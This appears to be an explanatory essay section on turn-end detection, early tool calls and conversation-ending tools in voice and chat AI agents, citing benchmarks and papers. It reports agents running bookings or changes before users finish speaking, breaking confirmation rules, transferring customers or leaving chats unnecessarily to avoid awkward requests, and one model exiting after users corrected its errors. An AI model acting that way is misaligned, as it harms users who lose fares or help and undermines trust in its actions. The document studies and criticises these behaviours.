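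The first question isn't always appropriate. The British GPs found their version pointless when a patient had just listed six problems, and one said that asking someone in tears about other complaints would belittle the one they had already raised. A caller who opens with "Two things" has already answered the question, and someone rebooking to get to a funeral shouldn't have to hear it straight away.

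Asking a third or fourth time mostly annoys people. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat assistant staffed by human workers who each had their own idea of when a conversation was over, and who often asked the same user several times whether there was anything else. One user, who wanted advice on what to eat after dental surgery, eventually replied "Why keep asking?" A single agent can avoid this by tracking whether it has already asked and whether anything has changed since.

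The advantage of "something" may not carry over to software. *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps* applies research on medical closings to the design of health apps, and warns that the way a doctor asks a final question may discourage patients from raising more concerns. But no published test appears to have compared "some" with "any" in a chatbot or voice agent. People may care less about what a machine seems to expect of them, or they may have heard "Is there anything else I can help you with?" so often that they say no out of habit. An airline could test this by randomly assigning the two wordings to its calls and counting how many callers ring back within a day about something they hadn't mentioned.

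## How voice systems decide that a speaker has finished

When the airline caller says "Okay, thanks", a voice agent first has to decide whether she has finished speaking. Engineers call this decision endpointing. The simplest method is a silence timer. The software detects when speech stops and treats the turn as over after a fixed period of silence, often half a second.

### What is wrong with a silence timer

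People pause in the middle of turns, to think or to look for a booking number, and a timer doesn't distinguish these pauses from the ones at the end of a turn. For *Computationally-Efficient Endpointing Features for Natural Spoken Interaction with Personal-Assistant Systems* (2014), Arsikere, Shriberg and Ozertem collected spoken requests for reminders, calendar entries, messages and searches. Their speech recogniser waited much longer than usual, so people could pause without being cut off. On these recordings, a standard 500 ms timer had a cutoff rate of 36%.

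The timer is still in use twelve years later. OpenAI's *Client Secrets*, a reference page for its real-time speech service, gives a default limit of 500 ms and warns that with shorter values the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user".

A longer limit interrupts fewer people but delays every reply. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, estimated this delay from six video calls in Turkish, with 578 turn ends and 633 pauses within turns. To interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses, a timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. The sample is small and the timer was simulated, so the exact figure could easily differ on an airline's phone line. But half of the pauses lasted at least half a second, and any fixed limit longer than most of those pauses would also be longer than a comfortable gap between turns.

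### Weighing a cut-in against a delay

Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, replaced the fixed limit with a rule that waits longer when the system is less sure. At each moment of a pause, the system can either speak or keep waiting. Let *P* be the probability that the user has finished. Speaking does harm only if she hasn't finished, so its expected cost is (1 − *P*)*C*, where *C* is the cost of a cut-in. Waiting does harm only if she has finished, and this harm grows with the length of the silence. After *t* milliseconds, its expected cost is *Pwt*, where *w* is the cost per millisecond. The system should speak once

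(1 − *P*)*C* < *Pwt*.

This follows from Raux and Eskenazi's starting principle of choosing the action with the lower expected cost. However, they state the comparison backwards, with the system ending the turn when the expected cost of speaking "becomes higher than that of waiting". A system built that way would interrupt at the start of nearly every pause, when the expected cost of waiting is still zero.

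This rule is the same as the one for hanging up on a caller, except that the harm of waiting grows instead of staying fixed. The required certainty is therefore *C*/(*C* + *wt*), which falls as the silence goes on.

Meanwhile *P* rises, because silence is evidence that the user has finished. Call the probability at the start of the pause *P*₀. If she has finished, the silence will continue until the system speaks. (This is an approximation, since she might eventually say "Hello?") If she hasn't finished, she may start again at any moment. Raux and Eskenazi cite evidence that the lengths of such pauses follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a pause lasting at least *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean. Bayes' rule then gives

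*P* = *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)e^(−*t*/*m*)).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a speaker has finished when she goes silent, and that pauses within a turn last 500 ms on average. The chance that she has finished rises to 73% after 500 ms of silence and 88% after a full second.

In their live system, Raux and Eskenazi set a penalty of 5,000 for a cut-in and 1 per millisecond for waiting, so a cut-in was as bad as staying silent when a finished caller had already waited five seconds. The table uses these settings with the same assumed mean pause of 500 ms, then shows the effect of raising the cut-in penalty tenfold.

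| Chance she has finished when the pause starts | Cut-in cost | Wait before speaking | Chance she has finished by then | Overall chance of a cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | about 870 ms | 85% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 5,000 | about 300 ms | 94% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 50,000 | about 1,690 ms | 97% | 1.7% |

The last row is the most interesting one for an agent that can do serious damage. Treating a cut-in as ten times as harmful less than doubles the wait, because every further half second of silence multiplies the odds that she has finished by about 2.7. Treating it as a thousand times as harmful as in the original case would lengthen the wait only to about 3.6 seconds. Extra caution adds little delay as long as the silence keeps providing evidence.

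The waits depend on the assumed pause length. The median pause in the Turkish calls was 500 ms, which implies a mean of about 720 ms if pause lengths follow an exponential distribution. With that mean, the wait in the first row would be about 1,090 ms.

Raux and Eskenazi estimated the starting probability with a statistical model trained on calls to a public phone line that gave out bus times. The model used what the system had just asked and what the caller had said so far. For example, a "yes" after "Going to the airport. Is this correct?" is very likely to be the whole answer. The most informative feature was a score for whether the recognised words looked like a complete utterance.

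The live system also had a shortcut, which the table leaves out. Until the silence had lasted 200 ms, the penalty for waiting was a flat 500 instead of growing from zero, so under the same rule the system could answer at once if it was more than 91% sure that the caller had finished. In tests on recordings, the shortcut ended 30 to 40% of turns before the speech detector had registered a pause.

Raux and Eskenazi then tested their rule on the bus line for ten days. It handled 171 calls, and a 555 ms timer handled 148. They had set both methods to have the same cut-in rate, about 6.3%, on earlier recordings. In the live calls, the rule answered 193 ms sooner on average. Its cut-in rate was also 1.5% lower, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The rule should achieve faster replies without more interruptions if its probabilities are reasonably accurate, and the trial showed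 no sign of more interruptions.

### How current systems compare with people

*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on about 30 hours of English conversation. The 106 voice actors were recorded in pairs, and their conversations ranged from casual chat to argument and storytelling. Three people labelled every stretch of speech to separate the ends of turns, where the other person took over, from pauses after which the same person went on.

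A system's reaction counted as finding the end of a turn if it came between a quarter of a second before the end and three seconds after it, and as a false positive if it came during a mid-turn pause. The table shows the results for four of the systems. Each median delay includes only the turn ends that the system found.

| System | Turn ends found | Mid-turn pauses taken for endings | Median delay |
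|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence-based mode | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI, semantic mode | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Voice activity projection (VAP) | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |

OpenAI's silence-based mode is a timer. Half of the mid-turn pauses in these conversations lasted longer than 0.51 seconds, so a 500 ms timer should go off in about half of them, and that is roughly what happened. (The match isn't perfect, since a 500 ms timer shouldn't have a median delay of 282 ms. The test may have used another setting or timed the events differently.)

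In the optional semantic mode, a classifier uses the speaker's words to estimate how likely they are to be done, and the system waits longer when that likelihood is low, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)*. This mode rarely interrupted anyone in the test, but it missed 70% of the turn ends. It may have detected some of these too late to count, because it can wait up to four seconds at its default setting and the test stopped counting after three.

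VAP, a research model that forecasts who will speak in the next few moments, has the best balance of the four. Jiang and colleagues chose its threshold on separate recordings, to find as many turn ends as possible while keeping false positives under 10%. VAP may also have benefited from forecasting both speakers' voices, because in these recordings the other person had often begun to reply before the turn was over. An agent on the phone can't use that clue, because the reply would be its own.

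Jiang and colleagues played one actor's side of the conversation to Gemini and counted the moment it started talking as the moment it decided the actor had finished. Gemini's delay therefore includes the time it took to produce a reply and send it over the network, so it doesn't measure endpointing alone.

Excluding interruptions, the human listeners began speaking a median of 151 ms before the other person finished. They could do this because they predicted the end of the turn instead of waiting for silence. None of the systems came near this without many false positives. The actors' timing may be too strict a standard for a customer service line, though, because they overlapped in 64% of their speaker changes, compared with 43% in an older collection of American telephone conversations. When the actors didn't overlap, they left a median gap of 380 ms, about the same as VAP's median delay.

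The best row in the table depends on what the agent will do next. If it will only say "Sure, which date?", some false positives are acceptable, since the caller will talk over it and carry on. If it will change her booking, the semantic mode's 1.8% looks much more attractive, and so does a wait of several seconds.

### Words, intonation and practice on the wrong speech

The evidence is mixed on whether understanding the caller's words makes a system much better at telling when she has finished. In the Turkish study, adding a language model's judgement of the words to the timer saved only about 0.1 seconds at the same 10% interruption rate.

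In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector seven times on customer service calls, once for each combination of three inputs: the general sound of the speech, its intonation and silences, and its words. With the first two inputs, the detector reacted too early in 7.8% of turns, with a median delay of 400 ms. Adding the words raised early reactions to 10.7% and shortened the delay by 40 ms. With the words alone, it reacted too early in about three quarters of turns.

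The likely reason is that a person can finish a sentence without finishing their turn. The typical turn in these calls lasted ten or eleven seconds, long enough for several sentences. A caller might say, "I need to change my flight. It's the one on Friday. My son is travelling with me." A detector that looks for complete sentences could interrupt her after any of the three.

This seems to contradict Raux and Eskenazi, who found that the best clue was whether the words looked complete. But their callers were mostly answering short questions from a bus information system, where one complete phrase is usually the whole turn. Raux and Eskenazi also used the words to adjust how long the system waited, whereas Sharon and colleagues used them as input to the decision at every moment. Sharon and colleagues suggest that future systems instead use words to keep waiting when a sentence is clearly unfinished.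 That seems sensible, since "I'd like to fly to" is strong evidence that more is coming, while a complete sentence like "My son is travelling with me" is only weak evidence that the speaker has finished.

"Okay, thanks" is particularly hard to judge because it is complete as it stands. If the caller is about to add "and could you also", only her intonation or the next second of audio can show it.

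A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of speech it was trained on. In *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026) trained the same design twice, once on 10,000 turns from calls between people and once on 10,000 single utterances addressed to machines. On call-centre recordings, the version trained on conversations reacted too early in 19.1% of turns, and the other in 71.5%. Single utterances contain fewer long pauses, so the second version had fewer examples of speakers pausing and then continuing. The test recordings were of people talking to people, and callers may pause differently when they know they are talking to software. Even so, good scores on short commands such as "set an alarm for seven" are weak evidence that a detector will work well on an airline's customer calls.

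### Early decisions that nobody hears

Some voice systems seem better at waiting for a speaker to finish than they are. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) split 30 spoken sentences in two and inserted 1.5 seconds of silence between the halves. A simple system with a 500 ms timer started talking in every pause. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1, also set to a 500 ms limit, stayed quiet in 87% of them.

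The difference probably comes from the delay in this model's replies rather than a longer wait before deciding that the user had finished. The limit must normally have passed during a pause three times as long, but the replies typically reached the listener almost 1.5 seconds after the user stopped, when the user was already talking again. He and colleagues couldn't check this explanation because the service doesn't report when its server started to speak.

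GPT-Live, a newer OpenAI system whose server keeps its own clock, sounded silent to a listener in 23 of the 30 pauses. According to the server's clock, it had started talking in 28 of the 30, but a delay of about 1.5 seconds from the network and buffering had moved most of that speech out of the pause. The model may have been more likely to interrupt in this test than it would be on a real call, because the sentences came from a speech synthesiser and the instructions asked it to correct grammar on request. Some of what it said in the pauses was unwanted grammar advice, such as "You don't need a comma".

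If an agent only speaks, deciding too early that the caller has finished does little harm when its reply is delayed, because the caller either never hears the reply or hears it at a moment when it fits. But if the agent makes a tool call to cancel a flight, the airline's database receives the cancellation whether or not the caller has heard anything. A team that judges its agent by how polite it sounds could therefore fail to notice that it makes tool calls too early.

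### Preparing a reply in advance

Some engineers deliberately design voice systems to decide early, so that users wait less for a reply. A typical system finishes transcribing the user, then writes a reply, then turns it into speech. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, start this work before the user has stopped talking.

In one system, a detector monitors the audio to predict whether the user's turn will end within a set time, such as 960 ms. When it predicts an ending, the system copies the state of the conversation, has the language model write the first ten or so words of a reply to what the user has said so far, and stores them as audio without playing it. If the ordinary endpointing software confirms within the set time that the user has finished, the stored audio plays immediately while the language model continues the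 reply from the full transcript. If the user keeps talking, the system resumes monitoring and discards the stored audio when it next predicts an ending. Computer scientists call this speculative execution, which means doing work before knowing whether it will be needed.

In their test, the average delay fell by 505 ms, from 1,195 to 690 ms. They describe the extra speculative computation as a 28.4% increase. More precisely, the system made about 28% of the false starts possible in turns of that length. This is a good trade-off for a company with spare computing power, because a false start wastes a little electricity and the user never notices it.

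Starting work early is worthwhile only if the system can discard that work. In separate tests on recorded dialogues, where somewhat more of the work was wasted, the detector made at least one false start in more than half of the turns. If each false start had sent a cancellation to the airline instead of storing some audio, the system would have been useless.

Researchers who apply the same idea to tools have therefore limited which ones may run early. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) allows early runs only for tools that use few resources and change nothing, such as a web search. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) sorts tools by hand into those that only read information, which may run while the user is still talking, and those that change something, which must wait for a final signal that everything needed has arrived.

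*SPECMEM* (2026), which concerns tool calls drafted before a system has verified them, separates safe from unsafe calls slightly differently. A developer marks each tool as safe or unsafe to run early, and a tool that changes something can count as safe if the system can hold back or compensate for its effects. The system may draft an unsafe call early but doesn't run it until it has verified the draft. The paper also considers letting unsafe calls run early when the draft looks likely enough to be right, and calls this "plausible but insufficient". A high chance of being right is a good reason to prepare a cancellation early, but if the system also runs it early and the draft is wrong, the caller loses the fare.

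The airline's agent can therefore look up later flights, and even fill in the cancellation form, while the caller is still explaining her problem. But the final signal in these systems shows only that the input is complete, so the agent still needs the caller's agreement before it submits the form.

### Tool calls made before the user has finished

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial voice agents wait in this way. Twelve speakers recorded 100 requests with natural hesitations, false starts and corrections. Each request called for one or more simulated tools, for tasks such as searching for flights, booking a ticket or cancelling a pending action. Five of the six systems process speech directly, and the sixth was a traditional chain of speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser.

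All five direct systems sometimes called a tool before the user had stopped speaking. Grok did this most often, at 41.6%, followed by Ultravox at 23.2%, Gemini Live 2.5 at 17.9%, Gemini Live 3.1 at 16.9% and GPT-Realtime at 10.8%. Lin and colleagues give one rate per system and don't separate harmless searches from bookings, so the rates don't measure how much damage the early calls would do.

A user can't always tell that an agent has acted early. Ultravox made far fewer early tool calls than Grok but talked over the user more often, in 47.9% of cases compared with 25.5%. It tended to say something like "Let me check on that" too soon and call its tools later. This is ruder but arguably safer, because an interrupted user knows that something has gone wrong and can object.

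Early tool calls matter most when users correct themselves. In one recording, the user asks about flights to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3 in the same turn. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the user finished, with Rome as the destination. GPT-Realtime called it 2.55 seconds after the user finished, with the correct city and date.

Waiting isn't enough by itself, though. The traditional chain called its tool 1.79 seconds after the user finished and still searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its speech recogniser, which had finalised the transcript before the correction came, so the language model never received the new destination. Ultravox called the tool 0.18 seconds before the user finished but had the right details, because the user had already given them. The agent needs to wait until the user has made the correction,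 and the end of the turn is only a rough guide to when that happens.

Across all the recordings with corrections, GPT-Realtime completed 58.8% of the requests, Gemini Live 2.5 47.1%, Gemini Live 3.1 and Ultravox 35.3% each, Grok 29.4% and the traditional chain 17.6%. The paper mentions 21 recordings with corrections, but these percentages match fractions of 17, so a single recording changes a score by about six points. A larger test could easily reorder the middle of the list, and the safer conclusion is that even the best system failed on about four in ten requests.

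Gemini Live 3.1 also gave no spoken answer to 22 of the 100 requests, but it had called tools in 86% of those cases. A caller who hears nothing will probably repeat her request, and if the first one went through, she may end up with two bookings.

In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) describe a system they built that can speak early without also acting early. One model handles the conversation and keeps listening while it speaks. When a request needs a tool, this model says a phrase lasting about a second, such as "Let me pull that up", and then passes the transcript to another model, which calls the tool. The phrase fills the silence and gives the transcript time to catch up with what the user has said.

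On the same 100 recordings, this system spoke before the user had finished about half the time, often with a short "Okay, I am here" during a hesitation. It kept listening, so the tool call that followed usually reflected the whole request. With its larger language model, it completed 48% of the requests, compared with 61% for GPT-Realtime, the best commercial system, in Hu and colleagues' own run. The principle behind the design is still sound, because saying "one moment" too early does very little harm and can give the caller time to change Rome to Milan.

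Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest in that comparison, at 65%. It ran as a turn-based system, so it had no chance to act early, whereas a live agent has to detect the end of the turn itself.

### What silence cannot settle

Raux and Eskenazi's rule works because a speaker who has more to say will probably start again soon, so each further moment of silence makes it more likely that she is done. If continued silence were equally likely whether or not she was done, *P* would stay at its starting value however long the system waited.

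In a typed chat, the user has already pressed "send", so an agent usually learns little by waiting. Some people do split a request over several messages, and a short wait may catch the second one. But if the agent is unsure whether the user wants an old booking cancelled, pausing for ten seconds before cancelling it delays the reply and tells the agent nothing, because the user will be silent during the pause whether or not they want the cancellation.

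A voice agent faces the same limit when it has to decide something other than whether the caller has finished speaking. Four seconds of silence after "Okay, thanks" is good evidence that she has finished, enough to satisfy the rule even with the penalty for cutting in set at five million, but it is no evidence that she wants to give up her old fare. Whether a question is worth her time depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The airline no longer sells her old fare, so the agent has to ask her before giving it up.

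## Assistants that can hang up, transfer or end a chat

Once the airline caller has answered the question about her old fare, the agent has to decide whether to keep talking, hang up or transfer her to a human colleague. Hanging up and transferring require terminal tools. Some general-purpose chatbots also have a terminal tool. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models one for closing chats with abusive users.

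### What the model has to go on

A model that can hang up receives the conversation so far, along with the hang-up tool's name, inputs and description. The developer usually has to explain in the description when to use the tool. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), the software company ServiceNow's test of voice agents, gives a detailed example. In the test, one AI system phones another and plays the customer. The simulated customer runs on a commercial platform with a built-in hang-up tool, and the researchers wrote the tool's description.

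The description lets the customer hang up in six situations: when the agent has confirmed that everything is done and the customer has said goodbye, or when the agent has started a transfer, made no progress for five turns in a row, said goodbye, said it can't do the rest, or reported an error. It also forbids the customer from hanging up in the same turn as they give information, ask for a transfer or approve an action.

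People on the phone rarely need that last rule. But a model playing the caller can write a sentence and request a tool in the same turn, so it can say "Yes, go ahead" and hang up before the agent has done anything. An airline could adapt the rule so that its own agent never hangs up in the same turn as it asks a question or gives the caller news she might want to respond to.

Even with a careful description, the model has to judge whether the caller is finished, often with less evidence than a human has. In a traditional chain, the language model reads only the speech recogniser's transcript. People recognise a pre-closing partly by its falling intonation, which a transcript leaves out, so an "okay" that offers to end the call looks the same as one that means "go on". Systems that process speech directly receive the sound, but EVA-Bench doesn't test whether they use it to recognise an ending.

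The platform can end a call without any decision by the model, either after a set period of silence or when the call reaches a maximum length. Bogavelli and colleagues switched the silence limit off and capped calls at ten minutes, about twice the average length. A cap like that could cut off a caller with several problems mid-sentence.

### Calls that end because the agent goes quiet

Neither EVA-Bench nor τ-bench measures how often agents hang up too early, because in both tests the customer normally ends the conversation. EVA-Bench does provide data on another unwanted ending, where the agent stops replying and the call times out.

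Each of 12 voice systems handled 213 scenarios five times. The scenarios covered flight changes, staff requests at healthcare employers and IT support. On average, the seven traditional chains brought 82% of their calls to a proper end, compared with 97% for the three systems that process speech directly. In five of the chains, 52% to 68% of the timeouts came after the customer said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". The paper doesn't establish the cause, but a turn detector or speech recogniser that misses very short replies would have this effect.

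A fault at this point is serious because a careful agent asks for confirmation just before it does something important. The airline caller could agree to give up her old fare, hear nothing, and not know whether she still has a ticket. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid this. The chain with the best overall accuracy score of the 12 systems, which used GPT-5.4 as its language model, properly finished only 66% of its calls.

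The systems that process speech directly stalled less but broke the company's rules more often, in 78% of conversations compared with 53% for the chains, which had fewer chances to break a rule when they stalled. The violations include making an irreversible change without the required confirmation, but also misstating a rule or skipping an identity check, so the figures don't show how often an agent acted too early.

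The same automatic judge also checks for agents that act on an ambiguous request without asking for clarification. Across all 12 systems, it gave 43.5% of conversations its lowest grade, reserved for errors with material consequences. That figure also mixes several kinds of error, but it is high enough that nobody should assume an agent has understood the caller just because it sounds ready to finish.

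An agent can also say goodbye before using the tool that marks a ticket as resolved. The instructions for a separate judge, which checks how the simulated customer behaved, describe this as the agent's mistake, not that of the customer who then hangs up. That seems right, since a customer can't be expected to remind the agent to use the tool. Bogavelli and colleagues don't count these cases.

### Transfers to a human

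A transfer is milder than a hang-up because someone else takes over the call. But the caller may still have to wait in a queue and explain everything again, and the company pays a person to do work the agent might have finished.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, counted how often agents used the transfer tool in τ-bench. They ran 60 customer service tasks four times with each of three kinds of simulated customer. Cooperative customers pursued their goal. The second kind also made requests that none of the agent's tools could satisfy, such as a special meal on a flight. Impatient customers wanted the same things as the cooperative ones but grew angry when the agent reported a failure or took too long. The table shows the number of transfers for each kind, apparently out of 240 runs.

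| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1-mini | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 17 | 16 | 27 |
| Adds unavailable requests | 58 | 39 | 78 |
| Impatient | 87 | 54 | 75 |

A transfer is the correct outcome in only eight of the 165 tasks in τ-bench. If the 60 tasks were typical, about 5% of runs, or 12 of every 240, should have ended in one. With cooperative customers, GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.5 came fairly close to that rate, though they did not necessarily transfer the right customers. With impatient customers, GPT-4.1-mini transferred the customer in 36% of runs.

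Shim and colleagues thought so many transfers would spoil their main experiment, so they removed the transfer tool and the eight tasks that required it. GPT-4.1-mini then completed almost the same share of the remaining tasks for impatient customers (45.1%) as for cooperative ones (45.5%), so many of the extra transfers were probably unnecessary by the benchmark's standard.

A real customer who is threatening to sue may well prefer a human, whatever the benchmark counts as correct. An agent that fails more than half of its tasks should arguably hand more of them to humans. But if impatience doesn't affect the agent's success rate, the customer's tone is a poor predictor of which tasks it will fail.

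The transfers after unavailable requests are harder to judge. A human might be able to order the special meal, so some of these transfers would make sense at a real airline. But the flight change the customer originally asked for was no harder than before, and if the agent transfers her at the first thing it can't do, she has to start that request again. The agent should normally finish what it can before offering a transfer.

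### Simulated customers who leave too soon

The software that plays the customer also ends conversations too early. In a check of four systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of calls, almost always because the simulated customer had behaved wrongly. Of the 714 calls flagged for such behaviour, 456 (63.9%) included a premature ending, the most common fault. If both figures describe the same set of calls, the customer hung up too early in about 7 or 8% of all calls. The simulated customer ran on GPT-5.1 and had the detailed description of its hang-up tool, including the rule against leaving in the same turn as an approval. An airline that relies on a well-written tool description alone should expect similar errors from its agent.

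The judge that checks the simulated customer's behaviour must flag a customer who says "Ok go ahead and transfer me. Goodbye" and hangs up before the agent has used the transfer tool. In a call between two people, the same words would do no harm, because the caller would stay on the line while the agent put the call through. The simulated customer doesn't wait for the second half of the terminal exchange, which here might be "Stay on the line, I'm transferring you now".

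Shim and colleagues use a simpler rule. When their simulated customer tries to end the conversation, a separate language model checks what the customer has just said. The conversation ends only if the customer is just thanking the agent or wants to stop out of anger. Any remaining question or instruction keeps it open. In their example, an agent reads out the details of a flight booking and asks for a "yes". The customer answers "Yes, please go ahead and proceed with the booking" and tries to leave in the same message. This would end the conversation before the agent could make the booking, so the check keeps it open.

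Both sets of rules agree with ordinary behaviour on this point, since someone who has just approved a booking would wait to hear that it worked. The rule about thanks matches ordinary behaviour less well. The woman who phoned the broadcaster Crandall said "Okay, thank you" and then remembered her compliment, but under Shim and colleagues' rule her thanks would have counted as an ending. This is safe in their simulator because another component lists everything in the customer's goal and adds anything still unsaid to the customer's last message. An agent that treated a real caller's thanks as an ending would have no such list.

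This also limits what the tests can show about agents. Shim and colleagues' customers can't leave until they have said everything important, and EVA-Bench's customers follow a fixed goal and decline any extras the agent offers. Neither test is designed to include a caller who wants a seat beside her child but will mention it only if the agent asks. An agent that always checks for further concerns could therefore score no better than one that never does. In one of their tests, Shim and colleagues instruct the agent to ask about other requests whenever the customer says thank you, but a customer who leaves after the thank-you may never hear the question.

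A better test could copy the studies of doctors. Each simulated caller would start with a written list of concerns and hold one back until the agent asked if there was more. Researchers could then count how many calls ended with an unmet concern and check whether asking for "something else" worked better than asking for "anything else".

### Claude's tool for ending abusive chats

Service agents end conversations because the work seems finished, whereas Claude's tool is for conversations that have gone badly wrong. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company developed the tool mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether they do and describes the tool as a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to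 end harmful conversations when it could, mostly after a user kept going despite repeated refusals.

The model may use the tool only if several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or if the user has explicitly asked it to end the chat. Anthropic tells the model not to use the tool if users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

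After the model ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it. They can start another chat straight away, and their other conversations are unaffected. They can also edit or retry an earlier message in the closed chat, which creates a new branch from that point. Anthropic included this option so that people wouldn't lose long and important conversations. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale of reversibility, the option makes the ending close to restorable, although an abusive user can also use it to return to the conversation.

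*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes further instructions to the model, taken from a screenshot posted online. The model must explicitly warn the user before it ends a chat. If the user asked to end the chat, they must also confirm that they understand the ending is permanent.

The assistant needs agreement only from a user who has asked to stop. Someone who types "let's end this here" may only mean that they are done for the day, and asking them to confirm catches that misunderstanding. If the assistant also needed an abusive user's agreement, that user could keep the conversation going for as long as they liked.

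The tool seems hard to trigger on purpose. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes the reporter's own attempt, in which the model kept chatting. One attempt is little evidence of the overall rate, but the result is consistent with a tool meant as a last resort.

### How often models leave when they can

Ensign and colleagues, two of whom were affiliated with Anthropic, studied what models do with an exit that has no such restrictions. Depending on the version, the model could leave by calling a tool, writing a fixed phrase, or answering a message, inserted after each of its replies, that asked whether it wanted to continue or leave. In every version, the researchers truthfully told the model that its choice wouldn't affect the current conversation. The results therefore show how often models choose to leave when leaving has no effect on the user,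 which may differ from how often they would leave if that ended the conversation.

The researchers took real conversations between people and ChatGPT models and had three smaller open models write a reply to every user message. Between 0.28% and 32% of conversations contained at least one choice to leave, depending on the model, the form of exit and the set of conversations.

These rates are probably too high for two reasons. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, and a separate test showed that this could make models leave up to four times as often. The inserted question also produced many false exits. After adjusting for both, Ensign and colleagues put the range at 0.06% to 7%. They applied the largest inflation they found to every case, so the true rates for some models could well be higher.

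They also had another AI model, DeepSeek R1, write 1,630 short test prompts, mostly harmful requests, then edited the prompts and tried them on many more models. The median rate of leaving the chat was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models.

The form of the exit affected which prompts made a model leave, as well as how often it left. A model given the tool left in response to noticeably different prompts than when it was given the fixed phrase or the inserted question. Rewording an option within one form mostly changed how often the model left. The order of the choices could also have a large effect. Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, left 59% of the time on harmless prompts when the inserted question mentioned leaving first, but 11% when it mentioned continuing first. That model is an extreme case, since it often left whatever the prompt was, and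 a larger model trained on the same data didn't behave this way. A company would therefore have to test the exact wording with the exact model it plans to use.

A model asked to check its own decision to leave a conversation may miss most of its mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B chose to leave at 8,319 points in one set of conversations, and 1,852 of these choices (22%) were mistakes of two kinds. In some, the user had been asking for translations or rewordings, and the model treated the inserted question as the next text to translate or reword. In others, the user had forgotten to attach a document, the model had asked for it, and it then mistook the inserted question for the document. When Ensign and colleagues asked the model to confirm that it wanted to leave, this caught three of the mistakes. Letting the model reason before answering raised that to 166, or 9%. A separate classifier, which examined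 the user's request and the model's last reply for signs of these mix-ups, worked better.

An agent may not gain much by asking itself whether it is sure the caller is finished, because whatever made it misread the conversation the first time is still present when it checks. Asking the caller can bring out information the agent lacks.

Some exits would be bad for users even though they weren't technical mistakes. Models sometimes left when a user wrote in capital letters, discussed writer's block or asked about unpleasant but normal aspects of the body. Qwen2.5-7B also left after users had correctly pointed out its errors. Its stated reason was that ending the conversation would stop the user from relying on wrong information, though a model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable. This behaviour would be a serious problem in a service agent, because a caller who says "No, I said Milan"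 is giving the agent the information it needs to fix the booking.

Models may even avoid answering by using a tool that wasn't meant for that. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, and the model called it instead of answering awkward requests. The extra transfers to a human in τ-bench may have a similar explanation. If a difficult conversation makes a model more likely to use any tool that lets it avoid answering, a transfer tool needs a stricter condition than "use this if you can't help".

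### Whose agreement an ending needs

People usually end a phone call together because either of them may still have something to say. An abusive user may also have more to say, but the assistant ends the chat to stop them from saying it. People can also end a conversation without inviting the other person to say more, as with "I gotta go". Anthropic's attempts to redirect the user and its explicit warning go further than that, because they give the user a last chance to change course before the chat closes.

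Ending a chat without the user's agreement can also protect people by stopping some harmful conversations when a model's refusals fail. Ensign and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules, on two small Qwen models. The jailbreaks made the models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. The researchers estimate that the share of cases in which a model would comply but also choose to leave rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Leaving might also end some conversations that should continue, since a user in crisis can look much like a hostile one. Anthropic's exception for people at risk addresses this if the model recognises them.

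Microsoft's Bing chatbot gives a good reason to keep such a tool narrow. According to a version of its instructions posted online, it had to end the conversation whenever there was confrontation or stress with the user. People complained that it ended conversations far too often. Ensign and colleagues suggest that Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial answers, which protected the company more than anyone in the conversation.

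How sure a model should be before it ends a conversation without the user's agreement depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. If wrongly closing a chat does about as much harm as continuing an abusive one, the model needs to be only a little more than 50% sure that the chat is abusive. That threshold may be reasonable for a chat that the user can reopen by retrying a message. A caller cut off by an airline has to queue again and may lose a seat while she waits, so the airline's agent needs to be much surer, and it will rarely have enough evidence without asking her.

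An exit can also be temporary. Auren, a paid app for personal growth built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a period that it chooses, with longer blocks for repeated or serious abuse. Ensign and colleagues propose letting the model stop replying while the conversation stays open, so that it can answer again if the user calms down or changes the subject. This would suit a text chat, but phone callers would take the silence for a fault, and EVA-Bench's results suggest that it often would be one.

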